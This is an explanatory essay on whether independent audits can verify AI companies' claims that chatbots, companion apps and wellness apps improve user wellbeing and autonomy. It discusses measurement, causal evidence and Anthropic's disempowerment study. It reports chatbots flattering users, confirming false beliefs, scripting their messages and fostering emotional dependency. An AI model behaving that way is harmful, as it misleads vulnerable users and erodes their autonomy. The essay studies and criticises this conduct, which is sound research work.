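# Can third-party audits verify claims that AI products improve user wellbeing?

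## What do AI companies claim about wellbeing, and what would it mean to verify a claim?

A wellbeing claim is a company's statement that its product leaves users better off or is designed with their good in mind. Such claims come from makers of general chatbots such as ChatGPT, companion apps, in which a chatbot plays a friend or partner, and wellness apps, which offer conversation and exercises for stress or low mood. Wellbeing is how well a person's life is going for them, and researchers measure it through mood, life satisfaction, daily functioning or symptoms. Many of the claims also concern autonomy, a person's ability to act on their own values and decisions, including a decision to stop using the product.

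One way to check a claim is a third-party audit, in which a body independent of the company tests the claim against stated criteria and reports what it found. Accountants have long done this for financial statements, and they now do it for carbon emissions and other sustainability figures. Whether an audit can also verify a claim like "our app makes people less lonely" depends largely on what kind of claim it is.

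### What the companies promise

In its August 2025 blog post *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, OpenAI writes that it builds ChatGPT "to help you thrive in all the ways you want" and that its goal "isn't to hold your attention". The company announced pop-up reminders to take a break during long sessions. It also said that when a user asks something like "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT should ask questions and weigh pros and cons rather than give a verdict. Earlier that year, OpenAI had withdrawn an update that made the model too agreeable. The company also conceded that its GPT-4o model had in rare instances missed signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

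Two months later, OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduced a panel of outside researchers and physicians who advise the company on what healthy interaction with AI should look like. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, pointed to the parental controls OpenAI had introduced the previous September and promised a "trusted contact" feature, which would notify someone chosen by the user when the user may need support. By then, more than 900 million people a week were using ChatGPT, in OpenAI's words, "to improve their daily lives". A court had also just brought together a number of mental health lawsuits over ChatGPT in one California proceeding.

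Companion and wellness apps make stronger claims. Replika, a companion app, reports more than 42 million users. "People become more social, more confident, more themselves," its chief executive, Dmytro Klochko, writes in Replika's *AI isn’t the problem, it just forgot real life* (2026), attributing the finding to research at Stanford and Harvard. Wysa, a wellness app that reports 6 million users, describes its benefits in more clinical terms. Its home page cites "peer-reviewed research showing improvements in mood and wellbeing outcomes", and elsewhere the company tells prospective buyers that the app "makes a measurable difference in the lives of those who use it".

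### Four kinds of claim

These sentences differ in what would make them true, and so in what an auditor would have to look at.

A **feature claim** is a claim that a product has a particular feature, such as OpenAI's break reminder. An auditor can open the product to check that the feature exists, but also has to test whether it works. When testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* discussed suicidal thoughts on accounts linked to a parent, the parental alerts never arrived.

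A **conduct claim** concerns how the product behaves in conversation, for example that ChatGPT helps a user think through a breakup and leaves the decision to them. One good reply is weak evidence for such a claim, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently on different days, or differently on the fortieth message than on the first. An auditor has to measure how often the product behaves as claimed over many conversations, and someone has to decide in advance what rate is good enough. Researchers can produce such conversations in bulk. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) used one AI model to play vulnerable users in repeated, multi-turn exchanges with nine chatbots.

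An **aim claim** is about what the company optimises for, such as "our goal isn't to hold your attention". Test conversations can't verify such a claim, because its truth depends on the company's internal targets and decisions. The public record on OpenAI is mixed. In the August post itself, OpenAI writes that it also looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that the product is useful. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a syndicated New York Times investigation, daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure for the product team by April 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable*, which draws on the same newspaper's reporting, adds that the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" in October 2025 and that the company wanted 5% more daily active users by the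 end of the year.

None of this shows that the August statement is false. A company can stop targeting time spent while still targeting return visits, and people do come back to things that help them. But "hold your attention" is vague enough that OpenAI could defend the statement by taking the phrase to mean minutes per session, while most readers take it to mean getting people to keep coming back. An auditor would first have to make the company choose a meaning. The auditor would then need the documents that show how the company makes decisions: the metrics on its dashboards, the criteria for releasing an update, the results of trials that give different users different versions, and any targets managers have to meet.

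An **outcome claim** is a claim that a product makes its users better off, such as Replika's "more social, more confident". Checking one requires evidence of how users fared and how the same people would have fared without the product, which makes it by far the most expensive kind of claim to check. The figures in marketing copy usually don't provide this evidence. Replika supports its claim with quotations from two users, taken from two published studies. Wysa reports that 91% of users find the app helpful, which measures satisfaction, and a "33% reduction in lost-time days", without explaining on its home page what it compared. It also cites a peer-reviewed study of 1,213 users in which people who had the app alongside human coaching averaged 6.57 coaching sessions, compared with 0.55 for people with coaching alone. This large difference in attendance does not by itself show that anyone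 felt better.

In practice, one sentence can mix these kinds of claim, and the ambiguity tends to favour the company. Replika describes its app as "designed to complement real-life relationships, not replace them". Read literally, this is an aim claim, and it would stay true even if half the users stopped seeing their friends. Most readers will probably read it as an outcome claim. The claim that 900 million people use ChatGPT "to improve their daily lives" has a similar problem. OpenAI can document the number from its logs, but the improvement needs separate evidence. An auditor's first job is therefore to split such sentences and say which part the evidence supports.

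### What an audit consists of

The most developed guidance on auditing something other than financial statements is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes standards for professional accountants worldwide. An audit under this standard involves at least three parties: the party responsible for the thing being examined, the practitioner who examines it, and the intended users, who will rely on the result. The practitioner gathers evidence, compares it with criteria (the benchmarks for judgment), and expresses a conclusion meant to raise the users' confidence.

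To verify the claim that ChatGPT shows a break reminder during long sessions, the criteria have to specify how long a session must be, on which devices and accounts the reminder should appear, and what share of missed reminders would count as failure. The evidence might be server logs plus a few hundred test sessions, and the opinion is a written statement of whether the claim holds by those criteria. Verifying an outcome claim involves the same parts, but also requires choosing who does the measuring. In what the IAASB calls an attestation engagement, the company measures the outcome and the auditor checks its work, which for wellbeing means reviewing the company's study of its users. In a direct engagement, the auditor does the measuring by running a new study.

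In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) adapt the vocabulary to AI developers, using "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true and "evaluation" for measuring what a system or an organisation is like. They define an audit as including both and requiring deep access to information that the company does not publish. They focus on safety and security, and they include addiction to AI and the facilitation of self-harm among the risks an auditor should cover. They don't cover companies that only build on other firms' models, but they argue that an audit of such a company is fully credible only if someone has audited the underlying model too. This matters for wellness and companion apps because an app maker that builds on another firm's model cannot vouch for everything the model does.

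Which errors count depends on the audit's intended users, because IAASB treats a misstatement as material if it could reasonably be expected to influence their decisions. A parent deciding whether to let a child use a chatbot wants to know whether the alert arrives. A school district wants to know whether the product will detect that a student is in crisis. Districts are already buying these products. Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* (2026) reports that one school-based app, Alongside, reaches more than 100,000 students in 19 US states. Insurers care about money. Wysa offers them "lower claims-related costs", and MassMutual, a US life insurer, gives eligible policyholders the Wysa app for free. Regulators have to decide whether to challenge the claims, and in the United States they can demand the evidence behind a health claim in an advertisement. Ordinary users have the most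 at stake and are the least able to check the claims. A single audit report is unlikely to suit all of these readers.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Auditors give opinions at two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then states the conclusion positively, as in "In our opinion, the reminders appeared as described." For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and states the conclusion negatively, as in "Nothing came to our attention to suggest that the reminders did not appear as described." A casual reader can easily mistake the second statement for the first. ICPAK's *ISSA 5000 Bulletin 1* (2025), a briefing from Kenya's institute of accountants on the new international standard for sustainability reports, describes the same two levels, so the distinction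 is already used well outside finance.

Under IAASB rules, a wellbeing claim that is unsuitable for reasonable assurance because nobody can measure its subject consistently is also unsuitable for limited assurance, the weaker kind. An auditor who fails to find enough evidence for reasonable assurance may not switch to limited assurance for that reason.

Brundage and colleagues propose a different scale for AI, with four AI Assurance Levels based on how much the auditor has to take on trust. At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies, while at the highest the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. They regard level 1 as the peak of current practice and think levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. The scale is directly relevant to aim claims, because the company holds nearly all the evidence for them and has the most to gain from choosing which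 parts to show.

### Audits, ratings, certifications and approvals

Companies and journalists use these words loosely, but they stand for different things.

| Form | What the examiner does | What the reader gets |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Tests a stated claim against stated criteria | An opinion, at a stated level of assurance |
| Rating | Scores products on the rater's own scale | A grade for comparing products |
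| Certification | Checks a product against a fixed standard | A mark that the company may display |
| Regulator's approval | Reviews the maker's evidence under a law | Permission to sell the product for a stated use |

Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, provides an example of a rating. Its reviewers posed as adolescents in more than 3,100 exchanges with five mental health apps, and scored three of the apps on principles such as "Support Human Connection". They rated Sonar, an app that schools buy, a minimal risk and Wysa an unacceptable one. The reviewers wanted to check the apps' claims, and the grade is useful to a parent. But they scored Wysa against their own principles and with teenagers in mind, so the grade does not settle whether Wysa improves the mood of adults, which is closer to what the company advertises. Common Sense Media discloses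 that its funders include makers of some of the technologies it evaluates, and says those companies have no say in testing or scoring.

Some labels, such as app-store age ratings, look like certification, but no independent examiner checks them. The ratings come from questionnaires that developers fill in themselves, as Common Sense Media points out. Youper, a mental health app for adults, was rated for ages 9 and up.

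An advisory council has a different role from an auditor. OpenAI says its wellbeing council's role is to advise and pose questions, and that "we remain responsible for the decisions we make". The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that in January 2026 the members unanimously opposed a planned "adult mode" for erotic conversation, partly because they feared emotional dependency. OpenAI shelved the feature indefinitely in March, after staff and investors also objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The council's advice may well have influenced that decision, but the council had no claim to test and no audit opinion to publish, and the public learned of its vote from a newspaper.

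### Rewriting "helps you thrive"

For a claim to be auditable, the criteria behind it must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. IAASB considers criteria reliable if different practitioners in similar circumstances would reach reasonably consistent results, and it rejects "vague descriptions of expectations". The claim "Helps you thrive in all the ways you want" clearly fails this test. One auditor might measure life satisfaction, another might count finished projects, and a third might ask users whether they were thriving. All three could work carefully and still reach conflicting conclusions. The words "in all the ways you want" add to the problem by giving every user a separate standard.

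OpenAI says that helping people thrive means being there when they are struggling, keeping them in control of their time, and guiding them through personal challenges without deciding for them. This definition is more concrete, but it replaces a claim about outcomes with claims about the product's features and conduct. ChatGPT could do all of this without making its users any happier. The company also judges ChatGPT by whether its staff would feel reassured if someone they loved turned to it for support. That may be a decent question for designers to ask, but an auditor has no way to test the answer.

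A testable version would read something like this:

> If US adults who score as lonely on a standard questionnaire are randomly assigned to receive either ChatGPT or a journaling app for twelve weeks, the ChatGPT group will finish at least 0.2 standard deviations less lonely on the same questionnaire than the journaling group.

OpenAI has not made this claim, and the numbers are only illustrative. A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread, and psychologists conventionally call a difference of 0.2 small. The claim specifies a population, so the company cannot choose the group that did best afterwards. It also specifies one outcome, though whether a loneliness questionnaire captures what matters is a separate question. The journaling app is the comparator, which is what people get instead of the product. Without a comparator, the company could take credit for recovery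 that would have happened anyway. The twelve-week period rules out a lift in mood that fades by the next morning. The minimum effect matters because a company with hundreds of millions of users could run a trial large enough to detect a difference that no user would notice.

The rewritten sentence is worth auditing because it could turn out to be false, but it is far narrower than the slogan. The IAASB allows an auditor to examine one aspect of a subject when suitable criteria exist only for that aspect, but the report may then need to make clear that it does not cover the whole. The IAASB also suggests that the auditor consider whether the company is leaving out parts of its work with less favourable results. For example, a company could pay for an audit that covers only lonely adults over twelve weeks, pass, and say nothing about teenagers or people who talk to the product for five hours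 a day.

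## Can wellbeing and autonomy be measured well enough to audit?

Suppose a company adopted the rewritten loneliness claim, and two auditors gave its users the same questionnaire and got the same scores. The auditors could still disagree about whether anyone's life had improved, because they could disagree about the questionnaire's construct validity, or how well it captures what it is meant to measure. Construct validity is hard to establish for wellbeing because people disagree about what a good life consists of, and each common questionnaire fits some views better than others.

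### Three accounts of wellbeing

Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into three groups, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* goes through the main objections to each.

Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you any experience you liked, such as writing a great novel, while you were actually plugged in and writing nothing. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake, which suggests that something besides experience matters. Hedonists can answer that people get more pleasure from activities they value for their own sake, so pleasure may explain why we care about really writing the novel. Nozick's objection also applies to companion apps, whose users may enjoy the experience of having a friend without having one.

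According to desire theories, a person's life goes well when they get what they want. These theories can account for Nozick's case because the novelist on the machine wanted to write a novel and didn't. They have trouble with Derek Parfit's example of a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving for itself every morning. The drug is free and always available, so the addict satisfies a strong desire every day and does very well if we simply add up satisfied desires. Defenders respond by giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole, or by counting only the desires a person would have if fully informed. Parfit's example also shows why return visits don't prove that a product is useful, since people may return only to satisfy a craving the product created.

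Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Critics call this elitist, so some philosophers prefer a hybrid view in which friendship benefits people only if they also enjoy or want it.

Statisticians already measure wellbeing, although philosophers still disagree about what it is. In its guidelines for official surveys, the OECD (2025) divides subjective wellbeing into how people evaluate their lives, how they feel, and eudaimonia, which is roughly a sense of meaning and of functioning well. Nearly 90% of OECD members now collect data on life satisfaction.

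### The questionnaires and what counts as a real change

The measures most relevant to an audit differ in what people report and in the account of wellbeing they come closest to.

| Measure | What people report | Score | Closest account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood sampling | How they feel right now, several times a day | Average over days or weeks | Pleasure |
| Satisfaction With Life Scale | Agreement with five statements about their life as a whole | 5 to 35 | Satisfied desires |
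| WHO-5 | How often in the past two weeks they felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in daily life | 0 to 100 | Mostly pleasure |
| UCLA loneliness scale, three items | How often they lack companionship, feel left out or feel isolated | 0 to 12 in the German version | Friendship as an objective good, but only as felt |
| PHQ-9 | How often in the past two weeks they had each of nine symptoms of depression | 0 to 27, higher is worse | None directly |

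The WHO-5 is short, free and widely used. WHO (2024) scores it by adding up five answers, each from 0 to 5, and multiplying the total by four. A result below 50 suggests poor mental wellbeing and a need for further assessment. *Test–retest reliability and measurement error of the WHO-5 Well-being Index* (Schougaard, Laurberg and colleagues, 2022) examined how stable the scores were among 145 Danish adults with type 1 diabetes who answered the questionnaire twice, typically five days apart. Reliability was 0.87, where 1 means perfect agreement. That is good for comparing groups but a little below the 0.90 that researchers recommend for judging individuals.

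An auditor using the WHO-5 can tell with some confidence whether users improved on average, but usually can't tell which ones did. *Perceived stress precedes declines in Well-being* describes a ten-point change on the WHO-5 as clinically relevant, a threshold researchers commonly use. But Schougaard and colleagues calculated that one person's score has to move by 18.56 points before measurement error is unlikely to explain the change. A user who gains twelve points may be much better off, or may have filled in the form on a better day. Across 400 users, the random error in the average change shrinks to about half a point.

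An average improvement can be real but too small to matter. *Psychometric evaluation and updated community norms of the WHO-5 well-being index* (Kliem, Lohmann et al., 2025) reported a standard deviation equal to about 23 points on the 100-point scale, from a survey of 2,515 people in Germany. The minimum effect in the illustrative loneliness claim was 0.2 standard deviations, which on the WHO-5 would be under five points, less than half the usual ten-point threshold. The average may also combine large gains for a few people with no gain for many. An auditor should ask for the share of people in each group who improved by at least ten points, as well as the mean.

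Researchers use different thresholds for a meaningful change on the PHQ-9. The scale itself is reliable. *Effect of depression screening on future depressive symptoms* cites a retest reliability of 0.84, with cut-offs for mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression at 5, 10, 15 and 20 points. For *How much change is enough?*, Kounali, Button and colleagues (2022) interviewed 400 UK patients with a recent history of depression or low mood four times, two weeks apart, and asked each time whether they felt better, worse or the same. Among patients with moderate symptoms, the scores of those who felt better had dropped by an average of 21%, and a fall of about 1.7 points was enough to make "better" a more likely answer than "the same". Yet *Real-World Effectiveness and Safety of Esketamine Nasal Spray in Treatment-Resistant Depression* sets the smallest important change at five points.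 A wellness app that lowered scores by three points would meet the 1.7-point threshold but not the five-point one, so the auditor has to fix the threshold before seeing the data.

Even a well-chosen threshold for improvement often doesn't match the patient's own judgment. *Effective dose 50 method as the minimal clinically important difference* reports that the PHQ-9 and patients' judgments of whether they had improved conflicted in 28% of cases. Kounali and colleagues also found that people with mild symptoms are unlikely to notice a benefit that people with moderate symptoms would notice. This is a problem for wellness apps aimed at people who are only slightly stressed or low.

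Loneliness scales have no threshold with comparable support. The three-item scale was internally consistent in the German survey (reliability coefficient 0.90), but a one-point change is only one step on one question. The usual American version has fewer answer options than the German one, so any claim has to state which version was used.

Life-satisfaction scores are fairly stable. When Ed Diener and colleagues introduced the Satisfaction With Life Scale in 1985, they reported a correlation of 0.82 between scores two months apart. Single questions and mood measures are less stable. In 2008, Alan Krueger and David Schkade found correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.7 over two weeks for overall satisfaction questions and for mood ratings that people reconstructed from the previous day. People sampled repeatedly about their mood also tend to report more negative feelings the first time they answer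 than later on, so mood can appear to improve before the product has had any effect. Researchers can estimate how large a mood change has to be to be meaningful by averaging the score changes of people who say they feel a little different from last time, but an auditor would have to do this for the mood scale in use.

People also use answer scales differently, so one person's 7 may be another's 8. The OECD still describes a research consensus that the data are meaningful for policy. They seem meaningful for audits too, as long as the auditor compares like with like.

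### When mood improves and friendships fade

An audit's verdict can still depend on which measure it uses. Suppose a man who lives alone starts talking to a companion app every evening. After three months, his WHO-5 score has risen from 48 to 60, a gain of more than ten points that takes him past the cut-off. Over the same period, he has gone from seeing friends twice a week to once a fortnight.

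If many users look like him, the company can accurately report a clinically relevant improvement in wellbeing. None of the five WHO-5 items or nine PHQ-9 symptoms concerns other people. The loneliness scale might also miss his lost evenings with friends, because he reports how often he feels he lacks companionship, and he now has a companion at any hour. In the German survey, Kliem and colleagues found a correlation of −0.54 between WHO-5 scores and loneliness, so differences in one account for only about 29% of the differences in the other. Someone can easily score well on wellbeing and still be lonely, or stop feeling lonely while losing touch with everyone. An auditor would have to count the evenings users spend with friends to detect the loss.

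A hedonist would say the man is better off, at least for now, and would want to know what happens to his mood if the company changes the companion or shuts it down. A desire theorist would ask whether he wanted company, which he has found, or wanted these friends and gradually replaced them with the companion because it was easier. An objective list theorist would say he has lost something valuable, whether or not he misses it. A hybrid theorist would first ask whether the friendships were any good, since evenings with people who belittle him may be no great loss.

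An auditor can't settle this argument, and a company that chooses its own measure is choosing a side. One answer is to test the company's claim as worded. An auditor would check "lifts your mood" with a mood scale and Replika's "more social" with a count of time spent with other people, which would show the claim to be false in this man's case. A broad claim like "improves wellbeing" would require both measures. For companion apps, criteria that left out human contact would probably be incomplete, because replacing friends is the obvious way such a product could do harm. The auditor should then report the two results separately, because combining them into a single score would require deciding how much improvement in mood makes up for losing a friend.

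### What autonomy means

"Keeps you in control" is at least as ambiguous as "helps you thrive". In an influential 1971 account, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt compared two kinds of drug addict. Both crave the drug and take it, but one wishes he didn't want it and the other is happy to want it. Frankfurt argued that people act freely when they want to be moved by the desire that moves them. Gerald Dworkin similarly described autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and either accept them or try to change them. In his early work, he also required this reflection to be independent, so approval produced by deception or manipulation doesn't count.

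This suggests that a survey could simply ask the man with the companion whether he would like to want it less than he does. Dworkin's condition is harder to check. If the companion tells him every night how much it will miss him, that may be part of why he approves of the habit. He can't easily tell whether it is, so the auditor would need to see the conversations.

Psychologists have a definition of autonomy that is easier to measure. Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory defines it as acting willingly rather than under pressure. Autonomy is one of the theory's three basic psychological needs, along with competence and relatedness (feeling connected to others), and researchers use questionnaires to measure how far people feel this need is satisfied. Under this definition, people can rely on someone else and still be autonomous, as long as they do so willingly.

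METUX, a model that Dorian Peters, Rafael Calvo and Ryan published in 2018, applies the theory to technology. They assess need satisfaction separately at several levels, from the decision to adopt a product, through its interface, up to the user's life as a whole. A companion app might do very well at the interface level, with clear menus, adjustable reminders and a personality the user can edit, but do badly at the life level if the user can no longer get through an evening without it. The company could truthfully say that users feel in control of the app, but most readers would take that to mean that users control how much they use it.

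Relational accounts, associated with feminist philosophers such as Catriona Mackenzie, Natalie Stoljar and Marina Oshana, put more weight on a person's circumstances. On these accounts, people become autonomous through relationships, and on the stronger versions, someone in another's power lacks autonomy even if they approve of the arrangement. An auditor using these accounts would ask who else the man can turn to and what say he has if the company changes or withdraws his companion, which a questionnaire about his feelings would not show.

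### Reported control and behavioural signs

It is easy to ask users whether they feel in control, and on some of these accounts their answers come close to measuring autonomy itself. But people misjudge their habits, so an auditor would also want behavioural evidence, which needs careful interpretation too.

Auditors can measure, for example, how easily users can quit an app. They can find users who say they want to cut down, ask them to do so for two weeks, and count how many manage it. This measures the gap between intention and behaviour, which is a better test than total use because someone who uses an app for three hours a day may be hooked or may simply like it. Auditors can also count how many screens a user must go through to delete an account.

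Auditors can see users handing over decisions in conversations, for instance when a user repeatedly asks "what should I do?" and adopts the answer unchanged. But people also reasonably defer to doctors and mechanics. Deference becomes a problem for autonomy when it leads people to judge or act against their own values, which an auditor can rarely tell from a transcript.

Skills are the easiest of these to test directly. The auditor could ask users to write a difficult message to a relative without the app, and again six months later. Deciding which skills count is harder. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) argue that losing a skill matters when people need it to see their situation accurately, judge what matters to them, or act on it. They don't regard losing the ability to navigate by the stars once you have GPS as disempowering. By the same standard, forgetting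 how to make up after a quarrel is probably harmful, unlike forgetting how to format a spreadsheet.

### Anthropic's study of disempowerment

A paper by Sharma and colleagues is the largest attempt so far to find signs of disempowerment in real use, covering 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. Sharma and most of the paper's resources came from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. The researchers consider people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Because a transcript seldom reveals someone's values, the researchers mainly measured "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation was of a kind that could lead to disempowerment.

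The researchers looked for three forms of distortion. In reality distortion, Claude might confirm a user's belief that a government agency is stalking them. In value judgment distortion, it might call a partner "toxic" and tell the user to leave. In action distortion, it might write every message to a romantic interest, which the user then sends word for word. The researchers also looked for four conditions that might make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, attachment to it, reliance on it, and personal vulnerability.

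One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each measure. A tool called Clio then grouped similar conversations and summarised them, so researchers could study patterns without reading individual users' chats.

Severe cases were rare. Anthropic gives the rates in its own summary of the study:

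| Form | Severe potential |
|---|---|
| Reality distortion | About 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Value judgment distortion | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | About 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases of each form were far more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. In the chart in Anthropic's summary, the first figure is closer to 9.5%. A companion app, where nearly every conversation is personal, could plausibly have a much higher overall rate than a general chatbot, even if the two behaved identically on each topic.

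To see how users felt, the researchers ran the same classifiers on more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three forms, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when the text showed signs that users had acted on Claude's value judgments or scripts, often with regret ("it wasn't me"), but above average when users had adopted false beliefs and appeared to act on them.

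These ratings are suggestive, but they come from people who chose to press a button, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious reply. The classifiers also deserve some scepticism. Over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". The initial screen also dropped a little over a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

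A bigger limitation for an auditor is that the researchers examined each conversation separately. Dependence develops over months, and a rate per conversation doesn't show what share of users are affected. The researchers found evidence of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and actual action distortion in 0.018%. They regard these rates as lower bounds, since someone who regrets sending a message may never come back to tell Claude. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether Claude, its users or the people giving feedback had changed.

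Anthropic also used its own model to grade its own product. It deserves credit for publishing unflattering results, along with the prompts and rating scales others would need to repeat the analysis on their own data. An outside auditor would still have to check the ratings against conversations Anthropic had not selected.

### Can a contented user be wrong?

The ratings raise an old problem about self-report. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster described how people lower their desires to fit what they can get, often without noticing, like the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Philosophers call the resulting desires adaptive preferences. Amartya Sen often cited a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers called their health poor or indifferent, but only 2.5% of the widows did, even though widows were particularly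 deprived. Martha Nussbaum made a similar point about women who had learned to expect so little that they saw nothing to complain about.

The man with the companion may be in this position. As his friends stop calling, he may stop wanting them to, and the life satisfaction he sincerely reports will then recover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a gentler case, in which an orphan raised in a monastery turns down work outside as a cook or a gardener because he has no idea what either would be like. He isn't unhappy, but his choice is weak evidence that the monastery is best for him.

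Critics could object that this is paternalistic, since an auditor has no business telling a grown man who says he is content that he isn't. The objection is strong for people who are housebound, or who find human company exhausting and have good reasons to prefer a chatbot. A researcher with a fixed list of goods would mark them down for living as they choose. People also adapt to disability and bereavement, and we don't usually think their later contentment is fake. If every contented user counts as adapted, no evidence could count against the theory, and an audit based on it would be worthless.

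However, measuring something other than contentment doesn't override anyone's choice. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a person can hold a demanding view of wellbeing and still oppose all interference in people's lives. The auditor is testing the company's claim, and the man can keep using the app whatever the report concludes. Nussbaum's solution was to focus on what people are able to do and leave them free not to do it. For this man, that means asking whether he still has friends he could call and knows how to make new ones. The charge of paternalism applies again if a regulator or an insurer later uses the report to take the product away from people who want it.

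The Claude ratings suggest that how much to trust self-reports depends on their subject. Users who sent scripted messages sometimes came to regret them, so asking again later may be enough to catch this kind of harm. Asking again would not help with users who had come to believe in conspiracies against them, because they stayed satisfied. Discounting their satisfaction isn't especially paternalistic, since people who believe they are being followed generally want to know whether it's true. No comparable fact determines how much solitude is good for someone, so the user's own view should count for much more on that question.

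Auditors could reduce the difficulty of measuring wellbeing and autonomy by asking users what they want before the product can change what they want. If a user wrote at sign-up that he hoped to meet people, seeing his friends less counts against the app by his own standard, but it may not if he wrote that he wanted someone to talk to at night.

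## What would show that the product caused the improvement?

After three months with his companion app, the man who lives alone had gained twelve points on the WHO-5. Even a perfect questionnaire couldn't show that the app caused the gain. He may have installed it in the worst week of his year, or found a better job in the second month. Nobody can observe how he would have felt without the app, so an auditor has to estimate that from similar people who did not get the app.

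### Why satisfied users and rising scores are weak evidence

A company's figures usually come from people who chose the product, kept using it and then agreed to answer a survey. These people differ from those who did none of these things. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year and found that people who felt less socially connected went on to use social chatbots more. A comparison of users with non-users would therefore make chatbots look harmful even if they had no effect. Self-selection can also make a product look better than it is. Someone who downloads a wellness app has often just decided to do something about their mood, and may also take up running that week, which could itself improve their mood.

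In August 2026, Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* reported on a survey of 1,131 users of Character.AI, where people talk to chatbots with invented personalities. Of these users, 244 also donated their chats. Among people with small social networks offline, heavy use was associated with lower wellbeing, especially if they had come for companionship. The app may have made them worse off, as the headline suggests, or they may have used it heavily because they were already doing badly. A survey of this kind can't show which.

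Before-and-after scores avoid comparing different people, but they are vulnerable to regression to the mean. People tend to look for help when they feel unusually bad, and such spells tend to pass. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a four-week trial of ChatGPT by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, in which each extra point of loneliness at the start predicted only 0.88 extra points at the end. The average participant began at 2.22 on a scale from 1 to 4, so by that ratio someone who began at 3.5 could end up about 0.15 points less lonely through regression alone. That is 0.2 standard deviations, as large as the minimum effect in the illustrative loneliness claim. A company that enrolled only lonely users and compared their scores before and after could report that drop as a success.

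Outside events can also improve users' wellbeing during a study. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested Flourish, a wellness app, on students during an autumn term. Loneliness fell among students who had the app, but also among those who didn't, presumably because they were making friends. Without the comparison group, the whole fall would have looked like an effect of the app.

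Dropout distorts satisfaction figures in particular. Suppose 1,000 people install an app, 600 stop using it, and 91% of the remaining 400 call it helpful. The company can advertise 91%, although only 364 of the original 1,000 called the app helpful. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to an AI chatbot and reported less loneliness. The article mentions no comparison group, so all these explanations remain possible.

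Users can enjoy a product that is making their lives worse. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) report one of the largest trials so far, with 12,365 French adults. They asked one group to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days, while the other group carried on as usual. According to Osmonbekov, people enjoyed these conversations. Yet the first group ended the month lonelier and less satisfied with their lives than the second. A user satisfaction survey of the first group would not have detected this.

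### What a randomised trial adds

In a randomised trial, researchers use a questionnaire to measure participants' loneliness, then have a computer randomly assign each person to the product or the comparator. With enough people, the two groups will be similar on average, including in ways the researchers didn't measure, so regression toward the mean and events such as holidays will affect both about equally. The researchers repeat the questionnaire at the end, and the difference between the groups is an estimate of the product's effect.

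Researchers should publish the outcomes they will measure and the calculations they will run before they see the data, so that they can't pick the best of twenty results afterwards. The French team did this in their analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026). Researchers should also compare everyone according to the group they were assigned to, including people who never opened the app, which is called intention-to-treat analysis. Leaving out people who lost interest would bring back self-selection.

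Dropout can bias even a randomised trial. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, asked some ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks and others for a single day. In the two-week group, 85.9% completed the final survey, compared with 74.3% in the one-day group, who stood to earn a much smaller bonus. If the people who dropped out were unusually lonely or cheerful, the remaining groups were no longer comparable.

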